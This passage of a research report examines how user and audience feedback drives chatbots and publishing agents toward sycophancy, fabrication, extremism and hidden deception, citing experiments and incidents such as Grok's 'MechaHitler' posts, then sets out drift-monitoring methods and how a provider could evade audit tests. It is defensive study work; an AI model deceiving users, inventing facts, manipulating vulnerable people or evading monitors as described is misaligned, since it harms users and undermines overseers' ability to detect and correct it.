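Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed subtle steering. Filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. When one user wanted a festival pass and the booking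 tool failed, the chatbot warned that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge was given the error message and instructions to treat hiding errors as deception, yet it let such replies through.

Language models can also misjudge good uses of feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared a model's revisions with and without user feedback. The feedback helped the model fix specific problems, but language-model judges often preferred the uncorrected versions. An operator who let such a judge decide which feedback to keep could therefore lose useful corrections and still train on some harmful approval.

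### Comparing the live tests with the simulation

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeated training and release would have been very costly and, in settings such as therapy talk, might have been unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that real users should be easier to exploit than annotators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves, while a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. The study and this argument make manipulation of real users more plausible but don't show how common it would be.

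They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai's. Such apps may attract people in distress regardless of how their models are trained, so these cases are not evidence that the reward caused the harm.

Meta's heart experiment measured how real people reacted to a product they were using and how large the effect was, which a simulation can't do. It shows that adding a reward for hearts can change a large chatbot's style and habits even when the helpfulness and safety rewards have most of the weight. The simulation had no separate rewards for helpfulness or safety, so it had less to offset the user ratings than Meta's system does.

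The simulation covers repeated rounds of feedback and labels the users who can be manipulated. A live service has no such labels, and a heart reaction to good advice looks the same as one to dangerous encouragement. The simulation could therefore reveal targeted harm, whereas Meta's averages would have missed any that occurred.

Meta's results don't rule out such targeting. If 2 percent of the 100,000 hearts in its training data came from people who reward harmful validation, the heart model was trained on 2,000 examples from them. Its input also included up to ten turns of each conversation, which may be enough to identify such users. Meta could check for it by selecting conversations in which users seem dependent on the chatbot or in crisis, having all three versions answer the same messages, and asking clinicians to rate the answers without knowing which version produced each one.

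## Judging the risk in AI agents that publish for an audience

A *content agent* is an AI system that chooses, writes and publishes material for an audience with little human editing. Because it sends the same post to all its readers, it can't single out the few people who reward harmful replies as easily as a chatbot, which can fit its reply to each person. But it can still invent facts, attack a group or flatter a faction, and readers who see only the post have nothing to check it against.

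Researchers have trained models to win over an audience, but usually for a single round. Several agents have published for months, but mostly without training on how people responded. The experiments show how much an audience can change a model's behavior in one round, while the public cases show how far agents can drift with little or no audience pressure.

### Winning a simulated audience

El and Zou's experiment had three tasks, one of which was writing social media posts. For sales, the same two models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote pitches for electronics on Amazon. For elections, they wrote campaign statements based on congressional candidates' biographies. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played the twenty personas and also wrote down each persona's thoughts on each message.

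El and Zou compared two ways of learning from this audience. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model trains on the message that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and ignores the losing message. *Text feedback* adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what each persona thought. The quantity that training reduces is then

−log P(preferred message) − λ Σ log P(persona's comment),

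where the sum covers all twenty personas and λ, the weight on the comments, is 1. A comment can point to the part of a message that worked, which a bare choice can't do.

With text feedback, Llama's new messages beat its old ones in 55.9 percent of sales contests and 54.9 percent of election contests, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. Qwen's new messages won 57.5 percent of social media contests but only 50.5 percent of sales contests. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged any it judged harmful. The table gives the percentage flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

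| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
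| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse under both methods. The exception is disinformation in Llama's posts. If the combinations were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would rise about 1 percent of the time. But they share two models and one judge, so they aren't independent. Each rate is based on about a thousand messages, and most of the individual rises are small enough to be chance. Only the rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is clearly too large for that, although comparing old and new messages item by item might reveal others.

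The figures in El and Zou's abstract sound more dramatic. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is Llama's margin over an even split after rejection fine-tuning. The marketing figure comes from Llama after text feedback, where misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from one model trained one way.

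Falsehood accompanied the models' success but can't account for most of it. Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6 percent of its sales pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won, they could have added at most 1.3 points to its share of sales contests won, which rose by 5.9 points. By the same calculation, falsehood could account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained with its posts.

El and Zou's examples suggest how that happens. In a pitch for a watch case, the untrained model left out the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft silicone, which the product listing did not mention. In a post about a bombing, the model trained with text feedback put the death toll at 80, while the news article reported at least 78. Specific details make a message more vivid, and inventing them carried no penalty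 because the personas never saw the listing or the article. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

The election statements moved more clearly toward a political extreme. In one example, the untrained model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", without saying against whom. After training, it said the candidate was opposing an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left".

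After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.1 percent of contests, no better than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. The increase is about five pitches and could be chance, but retraining a model on its own writing might also make it less faithful to its sources, whichever messages the audience picks. The main experiments had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so they can't separate this effect from that of the audience's choices. El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of the ten combinations. But each correlation can use only three versions of a model, and three points often fall close to a line.

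The simulated audience predicted people's choices in the one case El and Zou checked. They showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training and one after training with text feedback. People preferred the newer pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the simulated 55.9 percent. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that people prefer false ones, since only about one in forty was flagged as misleading.

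After the experiment's single round of audience response and retraining, outputs shifted slightly toward falsehood and populism in most cases, but became more accurate in one.

### Real clicks and measured persuasion

AdLlama, the model that Meta trained on ad clicks, wrote ads for real people, with money at stake. In training, Jiang and colleagues added a length penalty to the usual KL penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Rewarding predicted appeal had apparently also rewarded length, which nobody intended.

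The 6.7 percent rise in click rates was an increase from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or two more clicks per thousand views. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 percent, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads advertisers created, but not truthfulness or tone, so they can't show whether the ads became more extreme.

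Advertisers decided which of the model's suggestions to publish and could edit them first. Those who had AdLlama created 19.9 text variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others, which suggests that they liked what it wrote. Advertisers who know their product can remove false claims, but they may leave exaggerations in if they want clicks.

Meta trained AdLlama once, on past ads, so this loop also stopped after one round. Jiang and colleagues propose continuing it by training on the results of AI-written ads. They hope such a system would discover new kinds of ads by trying formats absent from the old data. In the reweighting model described earlier, new formats like these allow drift to continue beyond the range of outputs at launch.

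*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults that measured both persuasion and accuracy. Participants stated their opinion on a political issue, discussed the issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, then stated their opinion again. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

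Choosing replies this way made two open Llama models more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An operator could therefore build a highly persuasive agent from a small model without changing its weights. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. The same follows from the reweighting model, in which the push is proportional to the variance of the outputs.

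Language models and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that persuasion depended heavily on supplying information. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the open models. A model pushed to supply more facts than it can reliably produce may make some up, as Llama or Qwen did in the silicone case.

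The researchers chose which side each model argued for, so the reward could not move it toward a political extreme of its own. They found that the models moved toward falsehood. Like El and Zou, they applied the reward for only one cycle.

A discussion with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The gap was 2.9 points, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average. A content agent that sends everyone the same text therefore loses some persuasive power, mostly because it can't hold a conversation.

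Training on examples of success was much less effective than choosing among candidates. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.3 points and could easily have been chance. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also copies successful examples, yet it usually worked. This may be because their personas chose between two messages about the same item, whereas a conversation can succeed without a good argument if the person is easy to persuade. AdLlama's reward model also learned from close comparisons, between ads that differed only in their wording. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on each ad's click rate separately, it was worse at ranking similar texts. Comparing similar texts gives training a clearer signal about wording, and so pushes the model harder toward what the audience prefers.

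### Radio stations with few listeners

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, let four language models run internet radio stations. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, each had a $20 budget and the same starting prompt, which told it to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. Each controlled its station's music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, summarizes two reports by the company, from May and July.

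| Station and model | What it became | Listening hours after launch | Revenue after launch | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | Preoccupied with ethics and politics; once tried to stop broadcasting | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | Engaging, with bizarre recurring themes | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | Restrained | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
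| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | Stuck in repetitive loops, until Andon paused it | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

These personalities are more likely to have come from the differences between the models, the instruction to develop a personality, and the agents' own earlier broadcasts (which could influence what they said next) than from the pursuit of listeners. Andon did not publicize the stations until 14 May 2026, and before that they had broadcast for months to almost nobody, often drifting into repetitive patterns. A station could thus move far from its starting point without any audience reward.

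Thousands of people tuned in after the launch, but the listening hours up to early July average out to about twenty people at a time across all four stations. Andon also added a telephone line. Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style, while GPT engaged with them less. Claude's station drew 41 percent of all listening time, so warmth may have attracted listeners. The comparison is weak, because there were only four stations and they also differed in music and subject matter. Even if warmth did attract listeners, that wouldn't show that Claude became warmer as a result.

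Some listeners set out to manipulate the presenters. Grok accepted one dollar from someone, treated the payer as a major sponsor, and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners persuaded Gemini to switch languages and once talked it into broadcasting a Nazi marching song, for which it apologized. Being talked into extreme material directly is different from learning over many broadcasts that such material is rewarded. An operator can test for the difference by checking whether the behaviour continues after the people who asked for it have gone.

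The stations had most of what a feedback loop needs. Agents could see audience statistics, messages and their bank balance, and decide what to do next. Shimabukuro describes a setup with no retraining, so the agents could learn only through stored information and the prompt. They made little use of this setup. They could have bought advertising or looked for sponsors, but mostly bought songs, talked and reacted to what came in.

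The revenue figures suggest that if Andon trained the agents on income, the reward would not favour restraint. GPT's restrained station earned the least per listening hour, while Grok's, whose quality had broken down, earned about 50% more. But the figures are too small to rely on, since a few more sponsors could have reversed the order of the two stations. Andon's evidence is also only descriptive, with no scores for political stance or hostility over time, so it shows that the stations moved away from where they started, but not that they moved steadily toward an extreme.

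### Popular agents on Moltbook

Moltbook has far more agents than Andon's experiment, but the audience voting on their posts is also made up of agents. Feng and colleagues followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month, in January and February 2026, and concluded that votes made them post more and stray from their stated personas.

The first conclusion rests on the share of an agent's posts that came after its best-received one. Among the agents with the highest karma, the site's running measure of popularity, this share averaged about 60 percent. It fell to about 35 percent at the middle of the ranking. Simple arithmetic could produce much of that pattern. If votes had no effect and fell at random, the best-received post would be equally likely to be any of an agent's *n* posts, and the expected share of posts after it would be

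(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

This formula gives 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 47.5 percent for one with twenty. A share of 35 percent is therefore about what to expect from agents with three or four posts, and unpopular agents may well have posted that rarely. The most popular agents wrote 60 percent of their posts after their greatest success, which is more than the formula gives for any number of posts. Votes may have encouraged them, or their early posts may have received more attention because the site was new.

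The persona result has similar problems. Of 9,214 agents, 71 percent wrote posts that were less similar to their persona after their best-received post than before it. But agents were drifting from their personas anyway. Among those active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Posts were also only weakly aligned with personas overall, as only 6 percent were closer to their author's persona than nearly all randomly paired text.

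Trading commands further complicate the comparison. Machine-readable instructions for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57 percent of all posts on the site, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts score 0.345 for similarity, the average Feng and colleagues found before the best-received post, and its trading commands score 0.10. If it wrote no commands before its best post and 36 percent of its later posts were commands, its average would fall to 0.257, almost exactly what they found for later posts. Feng and colleagues do not mention removing the commands from this comparison.

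Of 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities unrelated to trading, about a third were complaints. Votes from other agents therefore seem an unlikely cause, and the hope of owning valuable tokens a more likely one. If so, a financial reward changed the site's content more than social approval did, though it pushed the content toward spam rather than extreme opinions.

Li, Li and Zhou's test with shuffled votes found no effect of votes on later posts. This is stronger evidence about learning from votes than a comparison of posts before and after a peak, because the shuffled data cover the same period and contain the same writing. The two studies can both be right, since an agent can stray from its persona without moving toward what its audience likes. The agents also had little feedback to learn from. Two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5 percent of conversations reached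 a reply to a reply.

An agent can stray from its persona without becoming hostile. Feng and colleagues found personal conflict in a similar share of posts on Moltbook and Reddit, but in a much smaller share of comments on Moltbook. The agents expressed more joy and trust than people did, and less anger. Hostile comments mostly went unanswered. The researchers did not compare hostility before and after an agent's best-received post, so the low overall level could hide a rise among the most popular agents.

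Moltbook's audience may still have preferred divisive material. Feng and colleagues cite work by Yukun Jiang and others, who found that attention on the site concentrated around polarizing stories about the platform. They also cite Ning Li, who traced many of the site's viral episodes to humans. If these findings hold, the audience favoured some extreme posts, but few agents learned from it. An operator who retrained an agent on the site's votes would complete the feedback loop by adding the learning that seems to have been missing.

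### When people or prompts do the selecting

Andy Ayrey started Truth Terminal, an AI-written account on X, in 2024. The account had an audience and made money from a cryptocurrency token it promoted. Ayrey approved its posts before they appeared, so readers saw only the posts he let through, which may differ considerably from what the model usually wrote.

A person who chooses which of a model's drafts to publish can strongly affect how extreme the published posts are, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the extremity of the drafts follows a bell curve. If the person publishes only the most extreme fifth, the posts will average 1.4 standard deviations more extreme than the average draft. If the person publishes only the mildest fifth, the posts will be milder by the same amount. Human approval can therefore restrain a content agent or make its published output more extreme, depending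 on what the person selects for.

Income gives an agent's owner a reason to look for whatever attracts buyers. If the owner approves more posts of the kind that raised a token's price, income affects what the agent publishes through the owner's decisions, one of the four channels described earlier, even if nobody retrains the model. To find out whether Truth Terminal moved toward an extreme as its token gained value, an auditor would have to score the rejected drafts as well as the posts. If the posts grew more extreme while the drafts stayed the same, that would suggest the owner's choices caused the change. If the drafts changed too, that would suggest the cause was the model or the material it was reading.

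In July 2025, a change to its instructions led Grok, the chatbot xAI runs as an account on X, to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler" within a day. Radio Big Boy's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, in which xAI blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" and said the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

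xAI went on to explain that the update was active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. By xAI's account, Grok set aside its usual values in some cases in order to engage the user, and reinforced hate speech that was already in the thread. xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete, and not its model. Still, the explanation fits how suddenly the behaviour appeared.

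Grok could do all of this without learning from its audience. A model told to be engaging relies on what it learned in training about what people find engaging, so the instruction affects its output before anyone has clicked or replied. Grok then imitated the tone of the hostile posts it was answering. Its output clearly moved toward an extreme, but in a single jump rather than by drifting over successive updates.

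According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok had already denied the Holocaust in May and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, then made the prompt public. The article also recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users baited it into racist statements in less than a day. Tay's users supplied the extreme material directly, as Gemini's listeners did.

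A prompt can still become part of a feedback loop if staff test several versions and keep the one that draws the most replies. Someone investigating an incident like Grok's therefore needs the results of past prompt tests as well as the prompt itself, to find out whether staff added an instruction to be engaging without testing it or kept it because it drew the most replies.

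## Detecting drift while the system is running

Anyone reading X in July 2025 could see that Grok had gone wrong. A system that changes slightly with each update is harder to catch, and its operator has to prepare before it starts learning. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze a baseline. Keep a working copy of the launch version with its prompt, settings and stored memory, a large sample of its outputs, and the judge that scored them.
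2. Fix a set of prompts for every later version to answer, and also draw a fresh random sample of live conversations or posts in each period.
3. Set up a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the launch version.
4. Score the fixed prompts, the live sample and the holdout's outputs on a schedule, in the same way each time.
5. Before the first reading, write down which result will trigger an investigation.

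The operator can also send this week's user prompts to the launch version and compare its answers with the current version's. Both versions answer the same prompts, so changes in what users ask can't explain any difference. This works best for opening messages, because later ones depend on what the chatbot has already said.

### Testing the baseline against itself

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so two runs of the same test will differ even if the system hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026) measured the size of this difference in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would decline resources or access that its task did not need. Two small open models, in 40 combinations of training and settings, took the full test twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about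 3 percentage points, so a change of that size on such a test is little evidence of drift.

The smallest change that a test will detect 80 percent of the time, at the 5 percent significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. In Kaplan's tests that was between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would have helped little, because the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the noise and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest.

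Drift may not show up in a single overall score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice. Its average score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score for declining unneeded resources fell by about 18 points. An operator should set a separate alarm for each kind of behaviour.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can also mask a change. Kaplan trained one such model on medical answers, three quarters of them harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct ones. The first model scored 1.2 points lower than the copy on the resources test with reasoning switched on, and 30.4 points lower with it switched off. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they should run the fixed prompts with reasoning on and off.

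### Keeping a holdout

Fixed prompts can't show what happens to people who use a system for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) combines what 26 experts from online platforms and universities knew about measuring these long-term effects. The experts agreed that short and long experiments usually lead to the same conclusion. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

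The exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter most for drift toward extremes. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking formula, including terms that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An operator who ended the test after one month would have concluded that removing the terms was good for the service.

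*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) offers one explanation for such reversals. Suppose a change raises weekly retention among casual users from 50 to 60 percent and lowers it among loyal users from 98 to 96 percent. In a one-week test with equal numbers of both, average retention rises from 74 to 78 percent. But a loyal user's expected stay falls from 50 weeks to 25, while a casual user's rises only from 2 weeks to 2.5.

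A holdout is useful only if the launch version stays the same. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan et al., 2023) showed that two recommenders that learn from shared data influence each other's results. If the holdout's recommender keeps training on everyone else's clicks, it will drift too. The operator can freeze it or train it only on the holdout's own clicks, which provide much less data. A frozen recommender may get worse as new topics appear, so a growing gap between the groups could come partly from the holdout's decline.

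Holdouts also deprive some users of improvements and take engineering work to maintain. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies often run holdouts for a long time and then end them without learning anything. This is less likely if companies decide in advance which scales to compare and when.

### Why week-to-week comparisons miss slow drift

Suppose a chatbot's rate of flattering answers rises by half a percentage point each week, and the operator's test can reliably detect a change of 3 points. A comparison with the previous week has only about an 8 percent chance of giving a significant result, barely more than the 5 percent chance if nothing had changed. A comparison with launch has an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by week six and is almost certain to detect it by week twelve.

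Week-to-week comparisons are still worth running because they show when a sudden change happened, such as a customer service agent learning that refunds earn high ratings.

Comparing each reading with launch separately still wastes information, since several slightly high readings in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. A *cumulative sum chart* adds them up. The operator first converts each reading to *z*, its distance from the baseline average in baseline standard deviations. A running total *S* starts at zero, and after each reading it becomes

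max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*),

with an alarm when *S* passes *h*. Common choices are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

*k* is set to half the shift the operator most wants to catch. If readings follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood ratio for a rise of δ versus no rise is δ(*z* − δ/2) for each reading. For a rise of one standard deviation, this is *z* − 0.5, so *S* adds up the evidence for such a rise. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long calm period doesn't delay the detection of a later change.

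The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with simulated readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading.

| Reading | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

None of these readings is two standard deviations above the baseline, so a simpler chart that raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline would have missed the change. The next table gives the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm.

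| True shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Single reading beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum catches small shifts much sooner, but the simpler chart is slightly faster for large ones, so it makes sense to run both. The cumulative sum also works for gradual drift. If the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at every reading, with no noise, *S* would pass 5 at the fifteenth reading.

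The figure of 465 applies to an operator who runs two sums, one for rises and one for falls. A sum that tracks only rises gives a false alarm about every 931 readings, according to tables from the software company SAS. With two sums, a false alarm comes about once in nine years if readings are weekly and about every 19 days if they are hourly. An operator who checks ten unrelated scales every week can expect a false alarm about every 47 weeks.

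These figures hold only if the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator sets the baseline average a quarter of a standard deviation too low, the rise-only sum gives a false alarm about every 142 readings instead of every 931. An average of 16 baseline readings will often be off by that much, so it is worth running the launch version many times before learning starts.

The figures also assume that readings are independent, which they often aren't. During an election campaign, the news account's posts might be more hostile for weeks in a row even if the program had not changed. The operator can remove much of this effect by charting the difference in hostility between the current version's posts and the launch version's posts on the same week's news.

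### Checking the data repeatedly

An ordinary significance test assumes that the operator tests the data once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. An operator who tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm. More checks raise that chance further.

*Anytime-valid tests* avoid this problem by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose 2 percent of answers were sycophantic at launch, and the operator bets that the rate is now 4 percent. The stake starts at 1. Each sycophantic answer multiplies it by 0.04/0.02, or 2, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 2 percent, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check after every answer and declare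 a change when the stake reaches 20, with at most that risk of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, this takes roughly 400 answers on average.

If the rate stays at 2 percent for a year, though, the stake will shrink to almost nothing, and a later change will take a long time to show. *E-detectors* (2022) describes methods for watching a system indefinitely. One version starts a new bet at every reading, adds up all the stakes, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. False alarms then come at least 1/α readings apart on average, so a threshold of 1,000 means no more than about one false alarm per thousand readings. An operator can also average several detectors, tuned to small and large changes, and keep the same guarantee. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these are the first known methods with a proven limit on false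 alarms for many kinds of data that don't follow a standard distribution.

### Finding harm to a small group

Standard benchmarks can miss a chatbot that harms only a few users, and so can an alarm based on all users. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and the rate of harmful answers they receive rises from 0.5 to 30 percent, while everyone else's rate stays at 0.5 percent. The overall rate becomes

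0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.09%.

To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level, the operator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations from each of the two versions. The table applies this formula to four ways of sampling.

| Sample | Rate before | Rate after | Conversations per version |
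|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.5% | 1.09% | about 3,600 |
| All users, with a judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers | 5.5% | 6.0% | about 27,000 |
| Half vulnerable users, half others | 0.5% | 15.3% | about 50 |
| Vulnerable users only | 0.5% | 30% | 20 to 30 |

The operator therefore needs to sample by type of user. Even a rough filter for vulnerable users, such as a search for conversations about loneliness or a crisis, cuts the sample from thousands to dozens. If only half of the conversations the filter selects come from vulnerable users, 50 per version are still enough. Without a filter, the operator would have to sort through about 1,500 conversations to find 30 from vulnerable users, which is still fewer than 3,600.

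Nobody can list every vulnerable group in advance, so the operator should also read the conversations that earned the highest reward. Suppose training reinforces the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Harmful conversations with vulnerable users make up 0.6 percent of the total. If all of them fall in the top sixteenth, a reviewer who reads 100 conversations from that group will find about ten harmful ones, compared with about one in a random 100. The top-rated conversations also have the most influence on the next update.

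### Reading traits inside the model

An operator with access to a model's internals can also look for drift there. Researchers at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes them as directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, making things up, and harmful intent. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The operator can measure how far a model has moved along each direction without having a judge score its answers. The same vectors can flag training data that is likely to shift a trait, so the operator could screen highly rated conversations before training on them.

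Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor on a similar principle. For each of seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy, they gave a model five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite, and paired each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions gave the trait's direction, **d**. During later training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model at regular intervals and computed

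drift = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · **d**.

A statistical model then used the seven drift values to predict how often the language model would give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues called a version dangerous if its measured rate of such answers was above 6 percent. In tests on three datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

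The seven-trait monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same check in sixteen, and afterwards in four. Because it takes little compute, it is mainly useful for signalling that a full behavioural test is due. It also needs calibration for each model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it unchanged to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version, and after recalibration it still missed 16 percent. They tested it on models trained on example answers, not with reinforcement learning, so it may not work for a model trained on audience rewards.

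Internal readings can also move when nothing harmful has happened. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful advice added a further shift about half that size. To separate harmful drift from the ordinary effects of training, an operator needs a comparison model trained in the same way on harmless data. But the readings did show the change that reasoning masked. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the power-seeking reading moved 71 percent as far as it did with entirely harmful answers, even though the model's behaviour with reasoning on had barely changed.

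### Testing whether a served model has changed

Many operators build on a model served by another company, which may change it without notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. Eleven services gave a different distribution of answers from the weights.

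Cheaper tests use a single output token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x" and records the log probabilities of its most likely first tokens. These fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It could detect a single step of further training, and an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned these probabilities.

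*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer, with the model's randomness set as low as possible. A tiny change in the model can break this near-tie, so that the same token comes first every time. The test cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

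These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more hostile or more polite. They don't help when an operator retrains its own model every few hours, because the operator already knows the model has changed. They also miss changes outside the model, such as a different audience or new entries in an agent's memory. They are most useful for explaining an alarm and for checking that the LLM judge is still the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could defeat them by recognising unusual test queries and sending those to the original model.

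### Auditing from outside

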